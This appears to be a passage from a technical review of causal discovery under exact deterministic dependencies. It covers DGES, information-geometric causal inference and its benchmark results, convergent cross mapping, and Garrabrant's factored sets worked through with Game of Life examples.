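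With enough data, any graph that violates the Markov condition scores worse because its likelihood is lower, and among the remaining graphs the score's penalty favours the one with the fewest edges. Exact search is therefore sure to find the true equivalence class if and only if the assumption holds. Li and colleagues extend this result from linear models, covered in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022), to nonlinear ones under mild conditions.

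Faithfulness implies the assumption, but the assumption can hold without faithfulness, as it does for the average of two bits. The true graph there has three edges. If Z depended directly on the two bits instead of on their average, the graph would need four. No other graph with three edges or fewer satisfies the Markov condition, so exact search finds the true one.

The copied chain, however, violates the assumption, because X − Y − Z and Y − X − Z both satisfy the Markov condition with two edges but are not equivalent. The same is true of X → Y → Z whenever Y is an exact function of X, so exact search does not solve the example Li and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Counting parameters instead of edges can break the tie in favour of X − Y − Z if Y has fewer possible values than X, but not if Y is a copy. The assumption can also fail when a direct effect cancels an indirect one,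 as in the earlier example, where a false graph needs one edge fewer than the true one.

Without the likelihood, a preference for few edges can select the wrong graph. The sparsest permutation algorithm, which *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) analyses, builds a graph for each possible ordering of the variables and keeps the one with the fewest edges. Usually, an earlier variable becomes a parent of a later one if the two are dependent given all the other earlier variables. Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, state this rule for distributions that give every combination of values a positive probability. The example of the average shows why that condition matters. In the order X₁, X₂, Y, Z, each possible parent of Z is independent of Z given the other two, so Z gets no parents. The resulting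 graph has only two edges, so the algorithm would choose it over the true graph.

### Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search

Exact search is too slow for large tables, so Li and colleagues restrict it to the part of the graph where exact dependencies occur. Their method, Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search (DGES), has three phases.

In phase 1, the algorithm uses regression to predict each variable from all the others. If the prediction leaves no error, the variable is part of an exact dependency. The algorithm then predicts each such variable from one other variable, then from two, and so on, to find the minimal deterministic clusters, which are the smallest sets in which some members determine another, such as height, weight and BMI. A flexible form of regression lets it find nonlinear relations too. Computed errors are never exactly zero, so errors below 0.001 counted as zero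 in the experiments.

Phase 2 is a modified greedy equivalence search over the whole table. The usual score for linear Gaussian data includes the term

−(n/2) · log σ²,

where n is the number of rows and σ² is the variance that a variable's parents leave unexplained. If the parents fix the variable exactly, σ² approaches zero and this term grows without limit. Li and colleagues replace σ² with σ² + ξ, where ξ is a small positive constant. They also change the rules for edges. When the current parents fix either end of a possible edge, the search ignores the apparent independence and treats the two variables as dependent, both when adding edges and when removing them. This avoids losing real connections but leaves redundant ones in the graph.

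Suppose a table contains three exam marks P, Q and R, their total T, and an admission score E that equals 2Q + R plus noise. Greedy search may first draw an arrow from T to E, because the total carries information about both relevant marks. It then adds arrows from P and R, since T, P and R together determine Q. Removing any of these three arrows would now make the fit worse, even though two arrows, from Q and R, would be enough.

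Phase 3 removes such surplus edges by running exact search on the clusters and their neighbours only. In the example, it finds the graph with arrows from Q and R. (If E were Q + R plus noise, arrows from T and P would fit equally well, because Q + R = T − P. The sparsest graph would then no longer be unique.)

Li and colleagues prove that DGES recovers the edges outside the clusters, and those between the clusters and the rest of the graph, up to Markov equivalence. The proof assumes the Markov condition, the sparsest Markov representation assumption, and that all failures of faithfulness come from exact dependencies. It also assumes that, in a cluster of n variables, fewer than n − 1 directly cause the same outside variable.

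A cluster of three variables shows why the limit is needed. Let T = P + Q and E = 2P + 3T plus noise. Then E also equals 5P + 3Q plus noise, and 5T − 2Q plus noise. All three versions need two arrows, so there is no basis for preferring the true one. For height, weight and BMI, this means the guarantee covers a disease that responds directly to one of the three, but not one that responds directly to two. For a cluster of two, it allows neither variable to be a direct cause.

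### Simulations, drug trials and census records

Li and colleagues tested DGES on random graphs with as many edges as variables and one or two clusters, each with at least three members. Linear graphs had 8 to 16 variables and nonlinear ones had 6 to 10, with ten random seeds per setting. They compared DGES with ordinary greedy search, Glymour's procedure and an exact search called A*, scoring only the edges between clusters and the other variables. DGES and A* generally did best, and greedy search beat Glymour's procedure. A* slowed down much more than DGES as the number of variables grew.

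The comparison with Glymour's procedure is less informative than it looks. This implementation excluded a variable from a conditioning set if its covariance with another variable exceeded 0.9, and a pairwise measure is poorly suited to clusters of three or more variables. For example, the sum of two independent variables with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them, although the two together determine it.

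For a test on real data, Li and colleagues used an open database of results from clinical trials. After cleaning, it had 32 variables and 4,194 samples. With the nonlinear score, DGES found three clusters, all of them correct:

- height, weight and BMI;
- the elimination rate, the clearance and the volume of distribution;
- the elimination rate and the half-life, which is ln 2 divided by the rate.

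DGES was less successful at directing the arrows. Height and weight determine BMI by definition, and Li and colleagues expected height to influence weight. DGES instead drew arrows from weight to BMI and from weight to height. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to common causes of BMI and height in the data, and partly to the method having no guarantee of correctness within a cluster. Outside the clusters, the nonlinear score produced some plausible edges that the linear score missed, such as one between age and medication, but the true graph is unknown, so they can't be checked against it.

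The second real dataset, from the US census, had five variables and 3,000 samples. One column was annual income and another was adjusted income, which in 2021 was the same figure multiplied by a constant. The three methods returned different graphs:

| Method | Edges returned | Number |
|---|---|---|
| DGES | sex → occupation ← income; adjusted income → income; sex → adjusted income ← age | 5 |
| Greedy search | occupation → sex; occupation − adjusted income; income − adjusted income; adjusted income − age; income → sex ← adjusted income | 6 |
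| PC | sex → occupation ← age; income − adjusted income | 3 |

PC fails as it did on the copied chain, leaving the two income columns joined only to each other. Greedy search connects both columns to sex, and DGES removes this duplication. But DGES draws the arrow from adjusted income to income, which is backwards because adjusted income is derived from income. It connects occupation to income, and sex and age to adjusted income, although swapping the two columns would give a graph that fits equally well. The example shows that DGES can reconnect a cluster with the rest of the table, but its choice of which income column gets each edge is arbitrary.

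### Weaker forms of faithfulness

Researchers are still looking for weaker substitutes for faithfulness, but the 2026 proposals mostly deal with parity and cancellation. In a noisy exclusive-or, Z is 1 when exactly one of two fair bits X and Y is 1, except that noise sometimes flips the result. Neither bit predicts Z on its own, so PC deletes both edges. The dependency is not exact, because every combination of values can occur. Marx and colleagues had already proposed an assumption that covers this case by allowing two causes to show their influence only jointly.

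*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) extends this idea to larger groups. Roughly, its assumption allows a dependence to appear only after conditioning on up to k other variables, as long as conditioning on more variables then doesn't remove it. A noisy parity of three bits needs k = 2. The copied chain violates the assumption for every k, because Y is constant once X is known, so conditioning on more variables can't restore its dependence on Z.

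Their algorithm looks for a variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In one test, a noisy output tended to be 1 when exactly one of three inputs was 1. With 100 samples, a standard method found 28% of the blanket, while theirs found 78% with k = 1 and all of it with k = 2. With 1,000 samples, all the methods found the whole blanket. Considering groups of variables can therefore help when data are scarce, even if faithfulness holds.

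Hourican and Quax's methods also require positive probabilities. One version protects pairs of variables that predict a third much better together than separately. It recovered both causes in all 20 samples of a noisy exclusive-or with an additional effect of Z, but it also added about one false edge per sample. Versions with only half the repair never recovered both causes. Another version returns every graph compatible with a weaker assumption, but none of its 400 searches on 12 or 20 variables had finished when the experiment ended.

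To handle cancellations, Jahn and colleagues replace faithfulness with a condition that becomes weaker as a parameter m increases. Their algorithm first estimates an undirected graph and then conditions on variables up to m steps away, not only on immediate neighbours, so it can still find the right separating set when a cancellation has hidden an edge. For large enough m, the condition excludes nothing, though the number of tests may grow doubly exponentially. The algorithm cannot handle exact linear dependencies, because it estimates the undirected graph from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which does not exist if one variable is an exact linear function of others.

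An algorithm can also recover the right equivalence class despite a cancellation if it happens not to run the misleading test. Franquesa Monés and colleagues give an example in which theirs does this.

Some influences cannot be detected by any of these methods. In an example from Kugler and colleagues, the sign of X₂ determines whether a noise term of +1 or −1 enters X₃ unchanged or with its sign flipped. Since both noise values are equally likely, X₂ and X₃ are independent once their common cause X₁ is known. This is another exclusive-or, but one input is unobserved noise, so it cannot be detected from any group of measured variables.

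Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that exact dependencies would break the relaxed forms of faithfulness known to them, because distributions with these dependencies violate the axioms behind graphs. Exact dependencies also break these newer proposals. Of the assumptions discussed here, only the sparsest Markov representation still holds under at least some exact dependencies.

### Arrows inside a cluster

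DGES assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones. A better search alone would not be enough to drop this assumption. According to *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026), the sparsest Markov representation assumption may no longer be weaker than faithfulness when there are hidden variables.

Yang and colleagues allow both hidden causes and exact dependencies, but only in linear models. They treat each variable as a mixture of independent sources and require every effect to contain a source that its direct cause lacks. This rules out copies but can allow the sum of two variables with different sources. Their method must also recover the mixture from the data, which is possible if, for example, the sources are not Gaussian.

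DGES also does not guarantee that the arrows inside a cluster are correct. Li and colleagues show that it can find them if two independent variables determine a third, because these form a collider. But in a chain where V₁ determines V₂ and V₂ determines V₃, it may connect all three to one another. A cautious analyst can treat a cluster as one variable with several components, though this gives up on finding the arrows inside it. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* notes that faithfulness can hold between such groups even if exact relations violate it within them.

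Those may be the arrows that matter for agents. Suppose the umbrella program now uses two facts, a forecast F of rain and a calendar entry G for a walk, and takes the umbrella only if both are 1. Let D be the decision, and let E be a noisy sensor reading of whether the umbrella stand is empty. If F and G are independent, the true graph F → D ← G with D → E is the unique sparsest graph, so exact search can distinguish the decision from the facts it depends on. The loss of information in the decision helps, since D = 0 does not reveal whether F, G or both were 0.

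If the data also include a column C for the value the program computes just before it acts, C and D agree in every row, so swapping them in the graph changes neither the fit nor the number of edges. DGES can put them in the same cluster, but it cannot determine that the computation produces the decision, or whether the stand is empty because of C or because of D. The original program follows a single forecast, so the forecast is a third identical column, which the search cannot distinguish from the other two.

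## One quantity as an exact function of another: inferring direction from the shape of the function

If a table has only two columns and Y = f(X), there are no conditional independences from which to infer the causal direction. When f is one-to-one, each variable is an exact function of the other, so X → Y and Y → X fit equally well. Noise would help, because if an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, a model of the same form usually doesn't fit in the reverse direction. An exact function has no noise, so we can infer the direction only from the shape of f and the distribution of the values.

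*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012, originally 2010) infers the direction of causation from the function and the distribution of its inputs. The method, called information-geometric causal inference, assumes that the two are unrelated when the input is the cause, as if they had been chosen separately.

### Comparing slopes in the two directions

Ideally, "unrelated" would mean that knowing the distribution doesn't help anyone describe the function more briefly, but no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description. Daniušis and colleagues use a simpler condition. Rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1, let f be increasing, and let p be the probability density of X. If X is the cause, then approximately

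∫ p(x) · log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx.

The left side is the average log slope of f, weighted by the distribution of X, and the right side is the unweighted average over the whole interval. The two are equal if values of X fall on steep stretches of f in proportion to the length of those stretches.

The right side is never positive, because f rises from 0 to 1, which makes its average slope 1, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. So if X is the cause, the left side should be negative, or zero if f is a straight line. In the other direction the average has the same size but the opposite sign, because the inverse function has slope 1/f′(x) at the point f(x). The rule is to compute both averages and choose the direction with the negative one. With real data, one sorts the points by x and averages the log of the slope between neighbours.

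For example, let X be uniform on [0, 1] and Y = X². The slope is 2x, so the forward average is

∫ log(2x) dx = log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31,

and the backward average is +0.31. The rule correctly chooses X → Y. The density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is also the slope of the inverse function √y. Someone who believed that Y caused X would have to accept that the values of Y happen to pile up exactly where the square root is steepest.

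The forward average also equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, so the rule treats the more evenly spread variable as the cause. A straight line gives zero in both directions. The method therefore can't determine a direction between Celsius and Fahrenheit, or between a bit and its copy. Inferring an order in such cases needs other tools, such as factored sets.

*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) gives two more intuitive arguments for the rule. The first is that log slopes are unlikely to have a large positive total. If inputs are drawn uniformly, the chance that their log slopes add up to c or more is at most e^(−c). In the example, the backward total for 100 points is about 31. If Y were a uniformly distributed cause, the chance of a total that large would be less than one in ten trillion. The second argument is based on counting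 the increasing functions that pass through all the data points on a fine grid. After a correction for the size of the grid, the rule picks the direction with more such functions. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) derives the same rule from a causal form of the principle that indistinguishable possibilities should have equal probabilities.

### Inputs that mislead the rule

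In all these arguments, a uniform input is the neutral case. Suppose X has density 2x on [0, 1], so that large values are more common, and Y is still X². The forward average is now log 2 − 1/2 ≈ +0.19, and the rule gives the wrong direction, from Y to X. No other method could do better from the data alone, because Y is now uniform and the joint distribution is exactly what a uniform Y and the mechanism X := √Y would produce.

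The inferred direction also depends on how one scales the variables. Daniušis and colleagues offer a second version, which takes a normal distribution as the neutral case and scales both variables to the same variance instead of the same range. This rescaling adds log σ_X − log σ_Y to the forward average, where σ is the standard deviation.

| Density of X, with Y = X² | Forward average, same range | Forward average, same variance |
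|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 (right) | −0.34 (right) |
| 2x | +0.19 (wrong) | −0.01 (right, barely) |
| 3x² | +0.36 (wrong) | +0.06 (wrong) |

Daniušis and colleagues found such disagreements between the two versions rare in their experiments. In their simulations, though, the same-range version inferred the wrong direction for Y = X² in all 100 runs when X came from a bell curve centred on 1 and cut off outside [0, 1]. It was right every time when the bell curve was centred on 0 or 0.5. For wavier functions, built from five randomly placed steps, it was right in 85% to 100% of runs, whatever the distribution of X.

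Janzing, Mooij and colleagues (2012), in *Information-geometric approach to inferring causal directions*, explain why waviness helps. If f has slope a up to some point x₀ and slope b beyond it, the two sides of the assumption differ by

(log a − log b) · (P(X < x₀) − x₀).

This discrepancy is large if the slopes differ a lot and the input favours one side. But if f consists of many short pieces with independently chosen slopes, and the input spreads over n of them, the errors mostly cancel and the discrepancy shrinks roughly like 1/√n. For a simple curve such as X², the errors are unlikely to cancel, so a correct answer depends a good deal on the choice of input.

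### The cause-effect benchmark

Early results on real data were encouraging. Daniušis and colleagues tried the method on 51 pairs of variables with a known direction, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. It inferred the correct direction for 78% of them, although most of the pairs were noisy. In 2012, four versions of the method scored between 69% and 75% on 70 pairs.

Daniušis and colleagues also tested the method on water levels at 22 German cities on the Rhine, where upstream levels influence downstream ones. It was right for 189 of the 231 pairs, but this is weaker evidence than 189 correct answers out of 231 independent decisions would be. The version they used compares two entropies, so it essentially gives each city one number, and all 231 decisions come from a single ranking of the 22 cities. Ranking the cities by any property of the measurements that changes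 steadily along the river would give either a good ordering or an exactly reversed one.

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) reports a much more thorough test. The benchmark has 100 pairs from 37 datasets. The test used the 95 pairs with one-dimensional variables, weighted so that each dataset counted equally. The original versions of the method still beat chance, but by less than before. Mooij and colleagues attribute the smaller margin to the larger set of pairs and the stricter weighting.

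They then scaled each variable to a standard deviation of 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of one billionth. The accuracy of the original same-range versions fell to chance, although no scientific conclusion should depend on such a small change. With the same-variance scaling, some small changes to the data pushed accuracy below chance.

The likely cause is rounding. Instruments record temperatures to a tenth of a degree, so many values coincide, and the original formulas skip these ties. The added noise turns each tie into a gap of about a billionth, whose logarithm is about −21, and a modest number of such gaps outweighs everything else in the average. In the entropy version, the variable with more ties then looks like the effect, so the inferred direction may depend on which instrument recorded fewer digits. Mooij and colleagues tried a slope formula that handles repeated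 values better, but it did not improve the results.

One of the most accurate versions on the benchmark, which also withstood the added noise, hardly uses the shape of the function. It divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and labels the variable with the smaller ratio the effect. For a uniform X and Y = X², the standard example, the ratios are 0.289 and 0.298, so this version wrongly labels X the effect. Its success on real pairs may reflect some regularity in how causes and effects are distributed, but that success gives little support to the idea that causes and functions are unrelated.

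The method was also unreliable on simulated data. All same-range versions performed close to chance. The accuracy of the same-variance versions ranged from below chance to over 90%, and was highest when the cause was nearly normally distributed, which is the assumption behind those versions. Even with little noise, where the method should do best, the results were disappointing, because many of the simulated functions were almost straight or not one-to-one. Mooij and colleagues say they don't fully understand the results.

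A rival method that relies on noise did well on both the real and the simulated data. It fits a curve in each direction and checks in which direction the leftover errors are independent of the supposed cause. One version scored 63% on the real pairs, give or take 10 points, but that isn't conclusive either. Because Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, they estimate that a score of 65% would be significant only with about 120 independent pairs. The benchmark has the equivalent of 37 independent pairs.

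### Linear models with several sources

The method fails for exact linear relations because their slope is constant. Yang and colleagues can recover directions in some of these cases if there are more than two variables. They assume that the variables are built from independent sources. If these sources are not Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover how much of each source every variable contains, up to the order and scale of the sources.

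Suppose two exam marks depend on a shared source A, such as general ability, and on a source of their own:

P := A + S₁, Q := A + S₂, T := P + Q.

T is the total of P and Q. The analysis shows that P contains A and S₁, that Q contains A and S₂, and that T contains all three. Under the model's assumption that an effect contains every source of its causes, T cannot cause P or Q. P is the only possible cause of T that contains S₁, so the amount of S₁ in T divided by the amount in P gives the effect of P on T, which is 1. The same calculation with S₂ gives the effect of Q on T. Subtracting both effects from T leaves nothing, so no source feeds T directly. The method has found both arrows into an exact sum despite a hidden common cause. Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search does not allow hidden common causes.

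Yang and colleagues prove that this works for almost all coefficients if and only if two conditions hold for each variable:

- a source that identifies one of its possible causes must not also feed the variable directly, and possible causes without such a source must share no direct source with it;
- any group of its possible causes must contain at least as many different sources as it has members.

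The method then recovers all the effects among the measured variables and the sources that feed each of them.

The example needs the first condition to rule out a possibility that the data can't rule out. If A and S₂ both affected T directly, as strongly as they affect Q, T would have exactly the same values without any influence from Q.

The requirement that an effect contain a source its direct cause lacks excludes copies, and it can also exclude BMI. On a logarithmic scale, BMI is a linear function of weight and height (weight minus twice height). If height influences weight, weight already contains the sources of both, so BMI contains no source that weight lacks.

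In simulations with 5 to 10 variables, the method recovered systems with exact relations more accurately than four established methods for linear non-Gaussian models. The method depends heavily on how well its first step separates the sources.

### Deterministic time series

Measurements over time add another clue, since causes come before their effects. The standard test, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, asks whether the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what the past of Y already allows. In a deterministic system it can miss a real influence. Consider

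Xₜ₊₁ = 3.8 Xₜ (1 − Xₜ), Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ (3.5 − 3.5 Yₜ − 0.1 Xₜ).

X influences Y but not the reverse. Rearranging the second equation, shifted back by one step, gives

Xₜ₋₁ = 10 · (3.5 − 3.5 Yₜ₋₁ − Yₜ / Yₜ₋₁).

Two successive values of Y therefore reveal X, and the first equation then gives Xₜ. Together these determine Yₜ₊₁, so the past of Y predicts its future perfectly, and the past of X can't improve on that. This is the copied chain again: conditioning on the past of Y makes its next value a constant. (A test based on linear regression might still find that X helps, but only because it cannot represent the exact relation.)

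*Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara et al., 2012) uses this obstacle as the basis for a test called convergent cross mapping. If X influences Y, the history of Y should contain information about X. To estimate X at a given moment, the test takes the last few values of Y, finds the other moments when Y's recent values were most similar, and uses the values of X at those moments. Estimates that improve as the time series gets longer and then level off are taken to show that X influences Y. Applied to sardines, anchovies and sea temperature off California, the test suggested that temperature influences both fish and that neither fish influences the other.

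The main criticism is that the test can find influence where there is none. When X drives Y very strongly, Y may become a function of X alone, say Yₜ₊₁ = h(Xₜ). The history of X then predicts Y perfectly, and the test reports influence in both directions, as Sugihara and colleagues acknowledged. Similar frequencies can also produce false positives. In *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, Sarah Cobey and Edward Baskerville (2016) simulated two strains of a pathogen, and the original test found interactions between independent strains that rose and fell at similar frequencies.

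### Policies that suit their inputs

Information-geometric inference requires a function that is unrelated to the distribution of its inputs, but a process that selects an agent's policy usually makes the two related. Suppose an agent observes X and responds with an action D = f(X) between 0 and 1, and selection favours policies that respond most sensitively to the most common observations. The best policy of this kind has a slope equal to the density of the observations, f′ = p. The forward average is then ∫ p log p, which is positive for any non-uniform X, so applying the same-range rule wrongly gives the action as the cause of the observation. The density 2x with Y = X² is an example. Real organisms can come close to this policy. Simon Laughlin reported in 1981 that certain cells in the fly's visual system have a response to contrast whose slope roughly matches the density of contrasts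 in natural scenes.

Janzing and colleagues warned in 2012 that intelligent design or a long process of adaptation, such as evolution, could break their assumption, and said that faithfulness has the same limitation. In their example, the inputs of a system drift towards the steep part of a fixed function because controlling the output brings a reward. With an agent, the function may instead adapt to the inputs, which can produce the same correlation between slope and density.

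Selection can also have the opposite effect. A policy that barely reacts to ordinary readings and reacts sharply to rare extremes is flat where its inputs are common. The rule then gets the direction right, but with a larger margin than the assumption justifies. The inferred direction therefore depends on what selection rewarded, which the two columns of data don't show. The assumption becomes more plausible if someone gives the finished agent observations unrelated to those that shaped its policy, but doing so is already an intervention.

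## The Game of Life: representing a deterministic computation as a factored set

All the methods so far start from a list of variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that choosing this list is already a large part of the problem. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may then reason with the wrong variables. Including every variable that can be defined on the set of possibilities would avoid the choice, but many of these variables are exact functions of one another, which causal graphs handle badly.

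A factored set represents a set of possibilities as a product of independent parts. Every variable is a function of those parts, whether or not it is also an exact function of another variable. A computation is a good example, because everything in it is an exact function of its starting state.

### Runs of the game as a product

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules are deterministic, so only the starting grid can be random.

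In this example, the starting board has five rows and seven columns, and a run includes only the cells whose states that board determines. Cells at the edge have neighbours off the board, so the determined region shrinks to three rows by five columns after one step, and to one row of three cells after two. Each starting board produces exactly one run, so there are 2³⁵ runs, about 34 billion. The set of runs is a product of 35 two-valued factors, one for each starting cell.

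In Garrabrant's definition, a factor is a partition of the set, meaning a way of sorting its elements into groups. A collection of partitions, each with at least two groups, is a factorisation if any choice of one group from each partition leaves exactly one element common to all the chosen groups. The 35 questions of the form "was this cell alive at the start?" give a factorisation. Questions about cells at a later step don't, because different starts can lead to the same position. For example, an empty board and a board with a single live cell are both empty one step later.

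The runs can also be factored in ways that don't use the starting cells alone. If we replace the question "was cell a alive?" with "were cells a and b in the same state?", the 35 answers still pick out one run. Even a set of eight elements has 1,681 factorisations. Choosing one means assuming which parts of the world are independent, and all the notions below depend on that choice.

### Histories on the board

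The history of a later cell is the smallest set of starting cells whose states settle it. After one step, this is the three-by-three square around the cell. After t steps, it is a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells. Influence really can come from the far corner of this square, as a small example shows (# is a live cell):

```
start      step 1     step 2
. . #      . . .      . . .
. . .      . # .      # # .
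# # .      # # .      . . #
# # .      # # .      # # .
```

On its own, the two-by-two block would never change. The extra live cell at the top right brings a fifth cell to life at step 1, and at step 2 the block's top left cell dies of overcrowding. The extra cell started two diagonal steps away from that top left cell, at the corner of the top left cell's five-by-five history.

On the larger board, P and Q are the cells in row 3, columns 2 and 6, after one step, and R is the cell in row 3, column 3, after two steps. The first grid marks the starting cells in the histories of P and Q. The second marks those in the histories of R and Q, with an asterisk where the two histories overlap.

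```
P and Q            R and Q
. . . . . . .      R R R R R . .
P P P . Q Q Q      R R R R * Q Q
P P P . Q Q Q      R R R R * Q Q
P P P . Q Q Q      R R R R * Q Q
. . . . . . .      R R R R R . .
```

P and Q have no starting cell in common, so they are structurally independent. If the starting cells are independent of one another, learning P gives no information about Q, however likely each starting cell is to be alive. P's history lies inside R's, so P is before R. Q and R share three starting cells but neither history contains the other, so they are neither independent nor ordered. They are structurally independent given the three shared cells, because Q then depends only on six other cells and R only on 22 others.

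The same reasoning applies to any two cells, one after s steps and the other after t. They are structurally independent exactly when their rows or their columns differ by more than s + t. The first is before the second exactly when their rows and their columns each differ by at most t − s.

"Before" here is weaker than "causes". Let N be the number of live cells among the nine starting cells around P. N has the same history as P, so N is also before R, even though no step of the game computes N.

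### The exact definitions

Garrabrant and colleagues restate the theory in terms of random variables and call the structure a factored space. It is a finite set that is a product of finite sets,

Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ.

The background variable Uᵢ gives the i-th coordinate of an element ω. A probability distribution factorises over Ω if the background variables are independent, so that P(ω) = P(ω₁) · P(ω₂) · … · P(ωₙ).

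A variable Y is derived from X on an event C if there is a function f such that Y(ω) = f(X(ω)) for every ω in C. If C is all of Ω, Y is a function of X. Every variable on Ω is derived from the background variables taken together, just as every variable in a structural causal model is a function of the noise terms.

The history of X, written H(X), is the smallest set J of indices such that X is derived from the background variables in J. For a pair of variables, H(X, Y) is the union of H(X) and H(Y).

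Conditioning on an event C adds a requirement. The conditional history H(X | C) is the smallest set J such that both of these hold:

- X is derived, on C, from the background variables in J;
- C is a product, C = C_J × C_K, where K contains the indices outside J, and C_J and C_K are the combinations of values that the two groups of coordinates take within C.

Two coin flips show why the second condition is needed. Suppose someone reports that the coins matched, so C = {00, 11}. Within C, either coin determines the first coin, so the first condition alone would allow both J = {1} and J = {2}. These sets are disjoint, and the empty set does not determine the coin, so there would be no smallest set. The second condition excludes both sets, because each coin can land either way within C, and the full product would also contain 01 and 10. The history of either coin, given that they matched, is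 therefore {1, 2}. This is the collider again, where learning about a common effect makes its causes dependent. In the Game of Life, learning that P is alive makes its nine starting cells dependent in the same way, and each then has all nine in its conditional history.

The other two notions are defined using histories. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z of Z, H(X | Z = z) and H(Y | Z = z) have no index in common. Garrabrant's 2021 paper calls this orthogonality. In structural time, X is before Y if H(X) is contained in H(Y), and strictly before if H(Y) also contains at least one other index. Structural time can equivalently be defined in terms of structural independence instead, with X before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X.

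Structural independence leaves out coincidences. With two fair coins, the first is independent of whether the two match, but only because the second is exactly fair. If the second lands heads 51% of the time, a head on the first makes a match slightly more likely. The histories {1} and {1, 2} overlap, so the independence is not structural. (Garrabrant and colleagues put the bias on the first coin in their version, which would leave this independence intact.)

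### Soundness and completeness

The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every distribution that factorises over Ω. It corresponds to the theorem about d-separation in causal graphs, but it covers every variable on Ω, including deterministic functions of other variables.

The first direction, soundness, takes little more than multiplication. Let C be the event Z = z, and let J be the history of X given C. C is a product of a part inside J and a part outside it, with probabilities c and d. Requiring X = x restricts only the inside part, and lowers its probability from c to some a. Y's history lies outside J, so requiring Y = y restricts only the outside part, from d to some b. Then

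P(x, z) · P(y, z) = (a · d) · (c · b) = (a · b) · (c · d) = P(x, y, z) · P(z),

which is conditional independence.

Completeness is harder. Suppose two events A and B are independent given C in every factorising distribution. Call a factor relevant to A if changing the distribution of that factor alone can change P(A | C). Take two distributions P and Q that differ only in factor i. Their half-and-half mixture also factorises, because only one factor differs. Writing out the independence of A and B in P, in Q and in the mixture, and cancelling what can be cancelled, leaves

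(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) · (P(B | C) − Q(B | C)) = 0.

So no single change to factor i can shift both events. The proof must also rule out one change shifting A and a different one shifting B. A change that shifts A still does so if P and Q vary slightly, so the shift in B must be zero for a whole region of such pairs. The shift in B is a polynomial in the factor probabilities when the denominators are cleared, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. Factor i is therefore irrelevant to B. The last and longest step shows that the relevant factors are exactly those in the history.

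Garrabrant first proved the theorem by turning events into polynomials and factoring them. For two coins, with h and t for heads and tails, the event that the first coin lands heads becomes h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ = h₁(h₂ + t₂), which splits into one piece per coin. The event that the coins match becomes h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which doesn't split. Conditioning on an event links the factors that appear in the same unsplittable piece of its polynomial.

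Garrabrant and colleagues also show that an independence must be structural if it holds throughout some open region of factorising distributions, however small. This carries over the standard defence of faithfulness, but treats only the probabilities of the background variables as drawn at random. Exact functions are part of the space, so they no longer count as improbable coincidences. The defence still fails if the probabilities are exact by design, as they are for a fair coin.

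### Intersection and composition

Six rules are useful for comparing the three notions of independence. The table omits a further variable W, which one may condition on throughout.

| Rule | Statement | Probability | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y, then Y ⊥ X | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Y | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Z given Y | yes | yes | yes |
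| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | If X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | no | yes | no |
| Composition | If X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | no | yes | yes |

The intersection axiom prevented any causal graph from matching the copied chain. Structural independence need not satisfy this axiom, because a history can be empty. If Y is an exact function of X, no background variables are needed to determine Y once X is known, so Y's history given X is empty. An empty history overlaps with nothing, so Y is structurally independent of everything given X, including its own effects. Without conditioning on X, Y's history is not empty and can overlap with the histories of those effects. Garrabrant's 2021 paper uses this as a test for exact functions, since Y is structurally independent of itself given X if and only if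 X determines Y.

Composition holds because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories. If X's history overlaps with neither Y's nor Z's, it can't overlap with their union. Probabilistic independence doesn't satisfy composition. For example, let X be a message, Y a random key of fair bits, and Z the encrypted text, which flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. The message is independent of the key alone and of the encrypted text alone, but the two together determine it.

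A factored space can't reproduce this pattern. If it made X structurally independent of Y and of Z, it would also have to make X independent of the pair (Y, Z), but X depends on the pair. So neither a factored space nor a causal graph can be a perfect map of perfect encryption. With the message and the key as factors, the histories of X and Z overlap because the encrypted text comes from the message. This overlap suggests that the encrypted text carries information about the message, which it doesn't. If the key bits are even slightly biased, the encrypted text does carry such information and the mismatch disappears.

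### A number, its parity and a noisy signal

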